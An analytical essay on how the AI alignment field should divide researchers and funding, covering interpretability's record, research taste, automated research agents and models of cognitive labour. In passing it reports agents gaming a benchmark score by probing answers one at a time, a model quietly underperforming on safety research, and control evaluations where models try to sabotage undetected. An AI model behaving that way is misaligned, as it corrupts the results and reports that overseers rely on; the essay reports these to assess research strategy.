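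Many people thought this was a good bet. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" that it could succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the subject grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

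In one early success, researchers found a "circuit", a set of connected parts inside a small language model, that works out which name should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Daniel Tan, who grew disappointed with this line of research, thinks this is still the most interesting circuit anyone has found in a language model. He argues that if the approach worked well, researchers would already have mapped many more circuits in larger models.

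In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. Later that year his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. It now picks a measurable task that stands in for an important safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. It designs new methods only when those fail.

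Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, went further in 2026. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for AI safety overall, because the people working on it could have done more useful work instead. He also thought the field's ambition had made its research worse, and wished people had become pragmatic sooner or made more careful claims about their progress.

If the number of researchers working on interpretability rose steadily from almost none to 300 over five years, they did about 750 researcher-years of work. That is more than everyone in McAleese's 2025 count of technical AI safety would do in a year. But Shlegeris's judgement depends on what the interpretability researchers would otherwise have done. Some might have worked on AI control, which Redwood favours, and others might never have joined the field.

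Braun replied that some mechanistic interpretability was still a good bet, as were agent foundations and the theory of deep learning. He excluded routine work with sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features. Ngo similarly praises the early work on circuits led by Chris Olah at Anthropic but not the later work with sparse autoencoders. So even defenders of interpretability accept that much of the work in it had little value, and a verdict on the whole field may be too broad to guide a funder.

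Some of the reasons people took up this direction had little to do with its prospects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer's main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, so the publication had no obvious reason to exaggerate grantmakers' influence. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza".

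In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, a participant recommended work that was immediately useful or that tested the field's central hopes, and advised against scaling up mediocre results to bigger models. Google DeepMind's team adopted something close to the first suggestion two years later, which supports the view that some people can judge directions in advance. But it is easy to credit sceptics after a direction has disappointed. The essay that praised interpretability in 2023 also expressed doubts about the Alignment Research Center's attempt to build mathematical tools for understanding models, and in 2026 Shlegeris said he was glad the Center had tried it. A funder in 2023 would have had trouble knowing which doubts to believe.

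A disappointing result doesn't prove that the project was a bad choice. Suppose an ambitious project has a 20% chance of producing 10 units of progress, and a safe one is certain to produce 1 unit. The ambitious project produces twice as much progress on average, even though it fails four times out of five. Ambitious interpretability may not have failed, since Lee Sharkey's team, among others, is still developing new methods. The stronger criticism is that hundreds of people joined before a smaller group had shown that the central idea worked.

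### Research taste

If a few people can judge directions well, the field should find them and learn from them, but people disagree about who they are. One person with long experience in AI safety grantmaking had only 10 to 20 people in mind as judges of ambitious proposals. Wentworth would look for people with strong technical skills, especially physicists. Others doubt that research taste carries over from another science, because it depends heavily on knowing the problem. They also expect most outside recruits to be machine-learning engineers, who would probably choose conventional projects.

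It takes a long time to find out whether a researcher has good taste in projects. Suppose an ordinary researcher picks a worthwhile project 20% of the time and a researcher with excellent taste does so 40% of the time. The researcher with excellent taste would need to finish about 30 projects to have an 80% chance of showing that their record was not luck. At three projects a year, that takes ten years. This assumes everyone can agree soon afterwards which projects were worthwhile, but in interpretability researchers still disagree about that after five years.

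Researchers can get faster feedback on smaller decisions. Someone who predicts an experiment's result finds out within days whether they were right, and can improve with practice. But they mostly learn how models behave, not whether the experiment was worth doing. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments because often the only way to test it is to think about it.

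This helps explain why MATS had mixed results when it tried to teach research taste. It put a lot of effort into this until at least 2024, according to people who have followed the programme. One of them thinks the attempt failed because MATS had no good way to tell whether anyone's taste had improved. Another was less negative but agreed that poor feedback was a major reason for the mixed results. Nobody seems to have published a test of fellows' judgement before and after the programme.

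MATS could test whether its training improves fellows' judgment of which directions are worth pursuing. At the start and end of the training, it could show fellows the plans of 40 finished projects they had not heard of, and ask which ones other teams later managed to repeat and build on. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would take the same test, and comparing the two groups' scores would show whether the training helped. The test would measure only one part of that judgment, because researchers can repeat and build on work that turns out not to matter.

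### How one funder chose

Funders have to choose before these disputes are settled. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed 21 technical research areas, with stars beside its favourites and daggers beside those where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants with several ideas to avoid the areas with daggers and, ideally, choose one with a star.

The funder's favourites included searching for inputs that make models break their developers' rules, and finding better ways to train models to follow those rules. It also starred backdoors and control evaluations, in which one team makes a model try to sabotage its work without getting caught while another team tries to use the model safely. Researchers can study all four on existing models. To choose problems that would last, the funder asked for cases where a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal, and excluded simple mistakes, which it expected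 to disappear as models improved.

This is a reasonable way to choose under uncertainty, but the ranking will also affect the evidence. If the largest funder asks for control evaluations, more people will publish them, so the number of papers will be weak evidence of whether independent researchers find the direction promising.

Coefficient Giving also funds less measurable work. In the 2026 discussion that Braun started, one of its grantmakers quickly recalled about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees. The grantmaker counted only projects by people who were trying to prevent misalignment and knew the field's literature well, and thought there were probably others. Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025.

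That weakens the claim that researchers with ambitious ideas can't get funding. Shlegeris didn't accept that funding is biased against them, but he agreed that jobs are, because AI companies push staff towards problems that matter to the companies now. Braun replied that someone doing ambitious research with a grant might earn more than ten times as much at an AI company.

Coefficient's grantmaker said it wanted to spend more on such work. One obstacle is that perhaps only a few dozen people can assess the most unusual proposals, and they often have favourite directions of their own. Another participant said that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders send them. If the same is true in other subjects, funders could get better advice without spending much.

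### How far do experts agree?

No published study seems to measure how closely alignment researchers agree about which directions are promising. The closest is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), for which McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance research. They had no consensus on the field's mistakes. Some complained of too much theory, others of too little independent thought, and others of support for the leading AI companies.

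These interviews can't show how much researchers agree. McLean did not discuss every topic with everyone, so if someone didn't mention a direction, that doesn't mean they rejected it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out the people most likely to think the whole field was on the wrong track. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* describes a more systematic effort that puts the same questions to a panel of 15 researchers and to ordinary readers. The panel includes a philosopher and a well-known blogger, so it is better suited to broad controversies than to ranking technical projects.

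A better study would ask 30 or more researchers to rate the same list of directions independently. Even weak agreement would be useful. If any two researchers' ratings correlated at only 0.2, the average ratings of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.7. If individual ratings correlated at 0.05, the panel averages would correlate at only about 0.34, and a funder's choices would depend heavily on which researchers it asked.

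Agreement among the experts would not show that they were right. A panel in 2023 would probably have rated mechanistic interpretability highly, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since abandoned its most ambitious goal. The study should therefore also ask the experts for checkable predictions, such as whether a method will catch hidden goals in models its inventors have never seen. After three years, funders would have some evidence about whose judgement to trust.

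## Do AI research agents remove the limit or move it?

AI agents can now run many of the experiments that junior alignment researchers used to run. An agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. In the production model, agents increase researcher time (R), and the benefit depends on how easily researcher time can replace mentor time (set by ρ).

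Take the earlier field with four units of researcher time and one of mentor time, and suppose agents multiply researcher time by ten.

| ρ | Research produced | Gain from then doubling mentor time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 times as much | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 3.2 times as much | 41% |
| −1 | 1.2 times as much | 95% |
| Towards −∞ | No change | 100% |

If ρ is −1, even unlimited researcher time would raise output by only 25%. But each mentor would become more valuable, because doubling mentor time would then double output, compared with a 67% increase before the agents arrived.

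Agents might also do part of a mentor's job, such as reviewing code. If they multiplied both inputs by ten, research would increase tenfold whatever the value of ρ. The useful share, q, would stay the same unless agents also chose better problems. So the model predicts that making experiments easier to run will move the limit to supervision, checking and choice of direction, except where agents are good at those too.

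### Can agents design experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. An example task they wrote but did not use is to pick the best tenth of a large collection of raw web text in nine languages for training a small language model.

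To separate judgement from programming skill, the study had each model or expert describe experiments in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code for all of them, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject first, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt became the standard.

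Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. It refused one task, so the result comes from the other seven. The efficiency comparison slightly favored the experts, because it set the average of several model runs against the best human attempt. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including the expert's pay.

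The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Recent progress has therefore sped up the models' work more than it has improved their final results.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. But the experts' submissions had no new components either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive.

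TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem that matters, because it gives everyone the problem and a quick, reliable way to score solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a real drop would matter for alignment, where most problems come without a scoring rule.

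*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing how well models choose problems. It measured how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers when given a pair of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 did so for 60% of 92 pairs (guessing would give 50%). Human researchers scored an estimated 77%, after they had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Models therefore seem further behind people at choosing projects than at designing experiments. However, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

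### Agents doing alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on "weak-to-strong supervision", the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to train AI that knows more than they do. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

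Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the team applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But one of their leading methods made no measurable difference when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production system.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the trial, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. They think the main limit is now moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without merely exploiting their flaws. Some of their agents worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which nobody on the team had foreseen. Their view of the limit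 fits the model's prediction. However, they build these agents, and the directions they find exciting may not be the right ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second, broader trial, in which agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training small models for about half an hour at a time. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also helped on a test they had never seen.

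For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the researchers tackled, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher.

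Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, over 30 runs of each kind. A mentor's advice about what to try may therefore add little on a problem with a reliable score. In the earlier trial, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped a lot, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. People may be more useful for getting agents to try different things than for telling them exactly what to do, although varied human ideas didn't help in the second trial either.

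Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten failures.

In both trials, people chose the problem and how to measure success. The agents greatly increased F, the amount of finished research, but whether that research was useful still depended on those choices.

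### Who checks the results?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that the field should try extremely hard to automate its work, because if AI speeds up AI development, people may be too slow to make the resulting systems safe without AI's help. He thinks it should be easier to build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best people than to align a superintelligent system directly, and that this AI could then help with the harder task.

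Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some research the aim is to raise a number, and anyone can see whether it rose. Ordinary science takes more judgement, but scientists can rely on experiments and proofs. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and hopes that huge numbers of automated experiments will produce better ways to check the third. Both of Anthropic's trials aimed to raise a number, so they support his argument only for the kind of research that is easiest to evaluate.

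*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could be disastrously misleading even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers can't safely release a very capable model to see whether it is aligned, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

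The risk grows when developers combine many results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' papers to share more of their errors than people's do, because the agents have the same training. Developers also can't assume that an agent will make a full effort, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

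For now, checking can take fairly little time. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But even quick checking limits how fast a field can progress. If choosing and checking take up a share s of the work in a project, and people still have to do both, agents that do everything else instantly can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/s. The maximum speedup is tenfold if s is 10% and 2.5-fold if s is 40%.

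Theoretical computer science is already short of people to check papers. In August 2026, Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, were becoming more frequent. STOC, one of those conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. For 2027, it lists 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. If three members of its 99-person committee read each paper, each member would read about 50.

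STOC blames AI tools that let people solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. Authors now have to put their names on submissions, make them public and record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Reviewers can also use AI, which may help them keep up.

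Theorists also have an advantage over alignment researchers, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't confirm that passing a safety test means a model is safe. Alignment researchers already compete for reviewers' time at crowded conferences. Submissions to ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000. ICLR now allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the area, so newcomers may be the first to lose out when reviewers are scarce.

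### Agents and the choice of topics

Agents could lower q if they draw researchers towards whatever agents do well. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens because research that uses AI is concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

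A narrowing of 4.63% is small, and the study mostly covers tools from the decades before research agents. More productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, although the advantage remained in comparisons of scientists who had started their careers in similar positions.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried varied much less. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training techniques. The scores still rose, but a field that relied on such agents could explore one approach very thoroughly and miss a better one.

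Agents could also help a field explore more directions. In the earlier example, ten people could test only two of ten possible directions, because each test took five people. If agents let one person do the work of five, the same ten people could test all ten and be certain to find the right one, provided they chose different directions and each had a test that agents could run. Mathematical work such as agent foundations might benefit a lot, since computers can check proofs, though they can't check whether a theorem is about the right thing.

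### Are junior researchers still worth training?

There is a good case for training fewer fellows. Many learn by running experiments within a mentor's research direction, and agents can now run such experiments for a few dollars an hour. The employers MATS interviewed already expected automation to make people with new research agendas more valuable. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists but only 11% fewer established ones. If an agent produces as much as a junior researcher and takes up less of a senior colleague's time, an employer who cares only about this year's research should choose the agent.

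But most future mentors will come from today's juniors. If agents led mentors to train one newcomer a year, instead of the two in the growth model's base case, the number of mentors would eventually stop growing, because the newcomers who became mentors would only replace those who left. The effect would go unnoticed for about four years, while people already in training continued to become mentors. Shorter training would not fix this, but a higher chance of becoming a mentor would help. Junior scientists who used AI were about 14% more likely to become established, and did so 1.4 years sooner. If newcomers' chance of becoming mentors also rose by 14%, the number of mentors would grow by about 1% a year instead of not growing.

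The choice depends on how long the field will need human mentors. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI models improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. Anyone who believes the forecast has little reason to start training mentors who would take four years to be ready.

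Anyone less certain should keep training juniors, but for different work. Fellows could spend more time choosing problems, designing tests and looking for mistakes in what agents produce. Agents might also speed up this training. A fellow who used them to finish 15 projects a year could show excellent research taste in two years instead of ten, provided others could soon tell which projects had been worthwhile.

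Fellows who hand every experiment to an agent may never learn to recognise a bad result. The best experts in TasteVal knew to measure random variation before trusting an improvement, and they probably learned this by running experiments themselves. A fellowship could have newcomers do a first project mostly by hand, then give them agents and judge them partly on the errors they catch.

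## Should the field expand quickly or concentrate its effort?

Deciding how many juniors to train is part of deciding how fast the field should grow. MATS wants it to grow quickly, while Wentworth wants it to be more selective. Both would bring in new people, so their main disagreement is over how many to recruit and whether to do so before the field knows which problems matter.

### The case for expanding quickly

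MATS argues that AI safety "needs to scale fast" for AI development to go well. It thinks the field has more promising ideas than people able to lead work on them, and more money than it can now use. MATS is a training programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasons still deserve an answer.

One reason to expand quickly is that exceptional researchers are rare and hard to spot in advance. MATS looks for people whom the usual routes into research might miss, including technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. Suppose one newcomer in 200 is exceptional. A field that tries 100 people has a 39% chance of finding at least one, and a field that tries 1,000 has a 99% chance. The value of finding one depends on how much better the best researchers are than the rest. In the earlier calculation, doubling the field raised its best contribution by 6% to 41%.

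This supports trying out many people, which doesn't require employing them all. A field could run 1,000 short fellowships a year and hire 50 of the fellows. But a trial works only if a capable mentor is paying attention. If each mentor had ten times as many fellows and was a tenth as likely to notice an exceptional one, trying 1,000 people would find no more exceptional researchers than trying 100.

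Another reason to expand now is that training is slow. If newcomers take four years to become mentors, the mentors of 2031 have to start about now. But slow training is also a reason for caution, because today's recruits will look for permanent jobs in a market that nobody can predict. Students who started PhDs during the NIH doubling had the same problem.

People from other fields may also bring methods that alignment researchers lack. *The Alignment Project*, a British government call for proposals, argues that no single discipline will be enough and that the field needs contributions from areas such as cognitive science and information theory. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, makes a related argument in the February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying that the hardest problems need independent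 teams that test different assumptions. These are good reasons to make the field more varied, but they only weakly support making it larger, because ten economists and ten cognitive scientists might bring more new methods than 500 extra machine-learning graduates.

Very capable AI may arrive soon. If it does, research done this year is more valuable, but newcomers will have less time to do enough research to justify the effort of training them.

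### The case for concentrating

People who favour concentration want to concentrate different things. Waldinger would concentrate PhD training in a few departments, and Shlegeris would have put fewer people into mechanistic interpretability. Yudkowsky doubts that a large sum of money would help much.

The most direct argument concerns mentors' time. A mentor with ten hours a week can give two fellows five hours each or ten fellows one hour each. If a fellow needs at least three hours a week to learn to work alone, taking two fellows produces two independent researchers and taking ten produces none. If fellows instead learn the same amount from every hour, the total learning is the same either way. Nobody has measured how learning depends on mentoring time in alignment. Evidence on large and small physics groups falls between these two cases.

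Weak research also takes up readers' time. Suppose a field publishes 500 papers a year, 50 of them excellent, then grows to 5,000, with 150 excellent. Someone who reads 100 of a year's papers at random would find about ten excellent ones before the growth and about three after it, even though the field now produces three times as many. Good recommendations would solve most of this problem, because few people choose their reading at random. But readers in large fields tend to fall back on already famous papers, which doesn't help them find excellent new ones.

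Growth that depends on one source of money can also end suddenly, and even a short gap in funding does damage. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied NIH laboratories whose grant renewals arrived late. In the two years around the delay, the laboratories cut their spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% in the worst. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff, though scientists with other grants cut those payments less. Alignment organisations could protect themselves similarly by having several funders whose grants end at different times.

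A team working on a hard problem is especially vulnerable to losing its funding, because it may go years without a result. If it breaks up, the field may lose what its members learned from failed attempts. With enough money for 50 team-years, a funder could support ten teams for five years each or 50 teams for one year each. The longer grants are better for problems that take years to understand, but if the funder chooses the ten teams badly, it may not find out until the money is spent.

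### When should a field divide its effort?

Philosophers of science have used simple models to work out when a field should pursue more than one direction. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Each chemist knew that X-rays offered the better chance, so they all used X-rays and never found the structure, because only guesswork would have worked. Each had chosen sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had taken the less promising method.

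Kitcher's historical example is Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that the forces required were impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory, which later turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if each member was being unreasonable.

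The same reasoning applies to alignment. Suppose there are two research directions and at most one of them can work. The first is workable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. If n people pursue a workable direction, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/τ), so each extra person adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Harder problems have a larger τ, which is the number of people needed for a 63% chance of success on a workable direction.

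If n of the field's N people work on the first direction, the field succeeds with probability

0.6(1 − e^(−n/τ)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−(N−n)/τ))

At the best split, an extra person would add the same amount to either direction, so 0.6e^(−n/τ) = 0.3e^(−(N−n)/τ). Solving for n gives

n = N/2 + (τ/2) ln(0.6/0.3)

If this comes to more than N, everyone should work on the first direction.

| People | τ | Best split | Chance of success | Chance if all choose the first direction | Chance with an even split |
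|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 64 and 36 | 66% | 55% | 64% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 and 0 | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| 400 | 200 | 269 and 131 | 59% | 52% | 57% |

A field that is small relative to its problem should therefore concentrate on one direction, while a larger field should spread out. When τ is 200, the first 139 people should all work on the more promising direction. Later recruits should split evenly between the two directions, so the more promising one keeps a lead of 139 people however large the field becomes.

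In this example, having more people matters more than dividing them well. Growing from 100 people to 400 raises the chance of success from 24% to 52% even if all the newcomers join the popular direction, and the best split adds only seven percentage points more. An even split of the 400 is almost as good as the best one, so a funder doesn't need to know the two chances precisely.

The size at which a field should start putting people on a second direction depends on how much the two directions' chances of working differ. If the chances were equal, an even split would be best at any size. If the second direction had only a 10% chance of working, a field with τ = 200 should put nobody on it until the field had about 360 people.

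Kitcher also considered problems on which a few people achieve almost nothing until enough others join. Suppose a direction needs 100 people to reach its full chance of success. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, 30 people would have only about a fifth of that chance. A field of 60 would then have a 39% chance of success if everyone worked on the first direction, but only 19% if it split evenly between two. A field of 200 could fully staff both directions and have a 90% chance. So the argument that hard problems need large, lasting teams is a good reason for a small field to concentrate, but it favors growth if the field can become large enough to staff two such teams.

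Ambition can spread researchers across directions without central planning. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone in the successful direction is equally likely to be the winner. Each person's chance of winning falls as a direction becomes more crowded, so some people leave it. With 100 people and τ = 40, they stop switching when about 85 are in the first direction and 15 in the second, which gives the field a 62% chance of success.

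This doesn't work when a direction needs many people, because the first person to switch gains almost nothing. Kitcher suggested that lab heads could solve this by taking their whole groups with them. Similarly, a funder that wanted to revive a neglected alignment agenda might do better to pay for a complete team than to persuade one researcher at a time.

The exact splits are not very reliable, because Kitcher assumes that everyone knows each approach's chances of success and can recognise a correct answer, and alignment researchers often can't do either. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg relaxed some of the assumptions in models of this type and found that the predictions could reverse.

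### How closely should researchers follow each other?

The chances of success in Kitcher's example are fixed, but real researchers revise their estimates as results come in, and early results can mislead them. Suppose a standard method works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time. If one group tries the new method 20 times, there is a 25% chance that it will succeed fewer than ten times and look worse than the standard one. If everyone hears about this and gives up on the new method, nobody will discover the mistake. If four groups each try it 20 times before comparing results, the chance that it looks worse to all four is 0.4%.

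Zollman (2007) simulated a community of scientists who learn from each other's experiments. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about their colleagues' results. But the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

In a 2010 model, Zollman found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs can keep an idea under study long enough to test it fairly. But if they also know little about each other's work, they may never agree on the truth. So variety helps until a field has learned enough to drop the weaker options. Medicine once dropped an option too early. After a large 1954 study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most doctors stopped considering that bacteria might cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s.

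An alignment funder could apply this by supporting each of several groups for a fixed period, regardless of what the others report during it, and then reviewing them all together. That would have suited the early years of mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers have also used models to test whether a field needs people who deliberately avoid what everyone else is doing. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) treated research approaches as places on a map with two hills, where height represented the importance of the results. "Mavericks" avoided places that others had visited, and "followers" preferred them. Ten mavericks found both hilltops in 99% of the simulations, while ten followers never did. Groups of 400 followers explored 17% of the worthwhile places, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, partly because the mavericks led followers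 to new areas.

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in the program that produced these numbers, which had looked like good evidence for funding a few mavericks. For example, the simulation also included researchers who ignored everyone else. The published description had them moving continually across the empty parts of the map, but in the program they stood still there 98% of the time. They took an average of 6,075 steps to find both hilltops, compared with 249 for researchers who wandered the empty areas at random.

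Alexander and colleagues concluded that the value of dividing labour depends on the shape of the map, which researchers may have no way of knowing. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) presents a different model, in which explorers and followers do better together, at least under some conditions. A funder can learn from this debate that mavericks are sometimes useful, but not how many to support.

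### The genome project and the war on cancer

Two large American research programmes offer a less artificial comparison. The Human Genome Project aimed to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA, a goal that anyone could check. Biologists already knew how to read DNA and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. The project began in 1990 and planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. It spent its early years largely on maps and better technology, and a few big centres later did most of the sequencing. The project announced an essentially complete sequence in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

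Concentrating effort made sense for the Human Genome Project because, as Weisberg and Muldoon point out, there is little value in reaching a goal of this kind twice. But the project still benefited when a private company, Celera, set out in 1998 to assemble the genome by a different method, because the competition pushed the public team to work faster.

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after campaigners had called for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years, but nobody understood how a normal cell becomes cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer with trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Much of the early work looked for viruses that cause cancer in people, but scientists now attribute only a minority of cases to viruses. The age-adjusted American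 death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

The cancer programme also did a lot of good. Doctors became much better at treating childhood leukaemia. Work on a virus that causes tumours in chickens led to the discovery in 1976 that the virus's cancer gene came from a normal gene in healthy cells, which helped to explain how cancer starts. Drugs based on this kind of knowledge arrived decades later.

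Two cases can't show how often large research programmes succeed. These two also differ in more than their scientific starting points, since a genome is one sequence and cancer is hundreds of diseases. But they do show that rapid spending on science doesn't always disappoint, and that a large budget can't guarantee a result by a given date.

The genome project and the cancer programme of 1971 both expanded quickly, so comparing them is more useful for deciding where to expand than whether to. Detecting backdoors is fairly close to the genome project, because researchers can check whether a method has worked. A large, coordinated programme with a schedule could suit that work. Aligning AI far more capable than people is closer to the cancer programme, so it would be safer to fund basic research and several competing approaches.

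### Paying scientists to change topic

Besides training many beginners or supporting a small elite, a funder can persuade established scientists to move into alignment. They need less supervision than beginners and could become mentors sooner, but they have more to give up.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how reluctant scientists are to work outside their usual subject. He used data on NIH calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, for which the agency sets aside $2 million to $3 million. If scientists ignore a well-funded call on an unfamiliar topic but compete for a smaller one close to their own work, their choices show how much they dislike changing direction.

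Scientists strongly dislike changing research direction. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding before accepting a project 30% different from their earlier work, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to earlier work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

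The $4 million is a research budget, so the funder also gets the research it pays for. Myers found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because they attract more productive scientists. But the change in research topic may not last. Myers compared winners with scientists who had equally good proposals but a lower chance of funding because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

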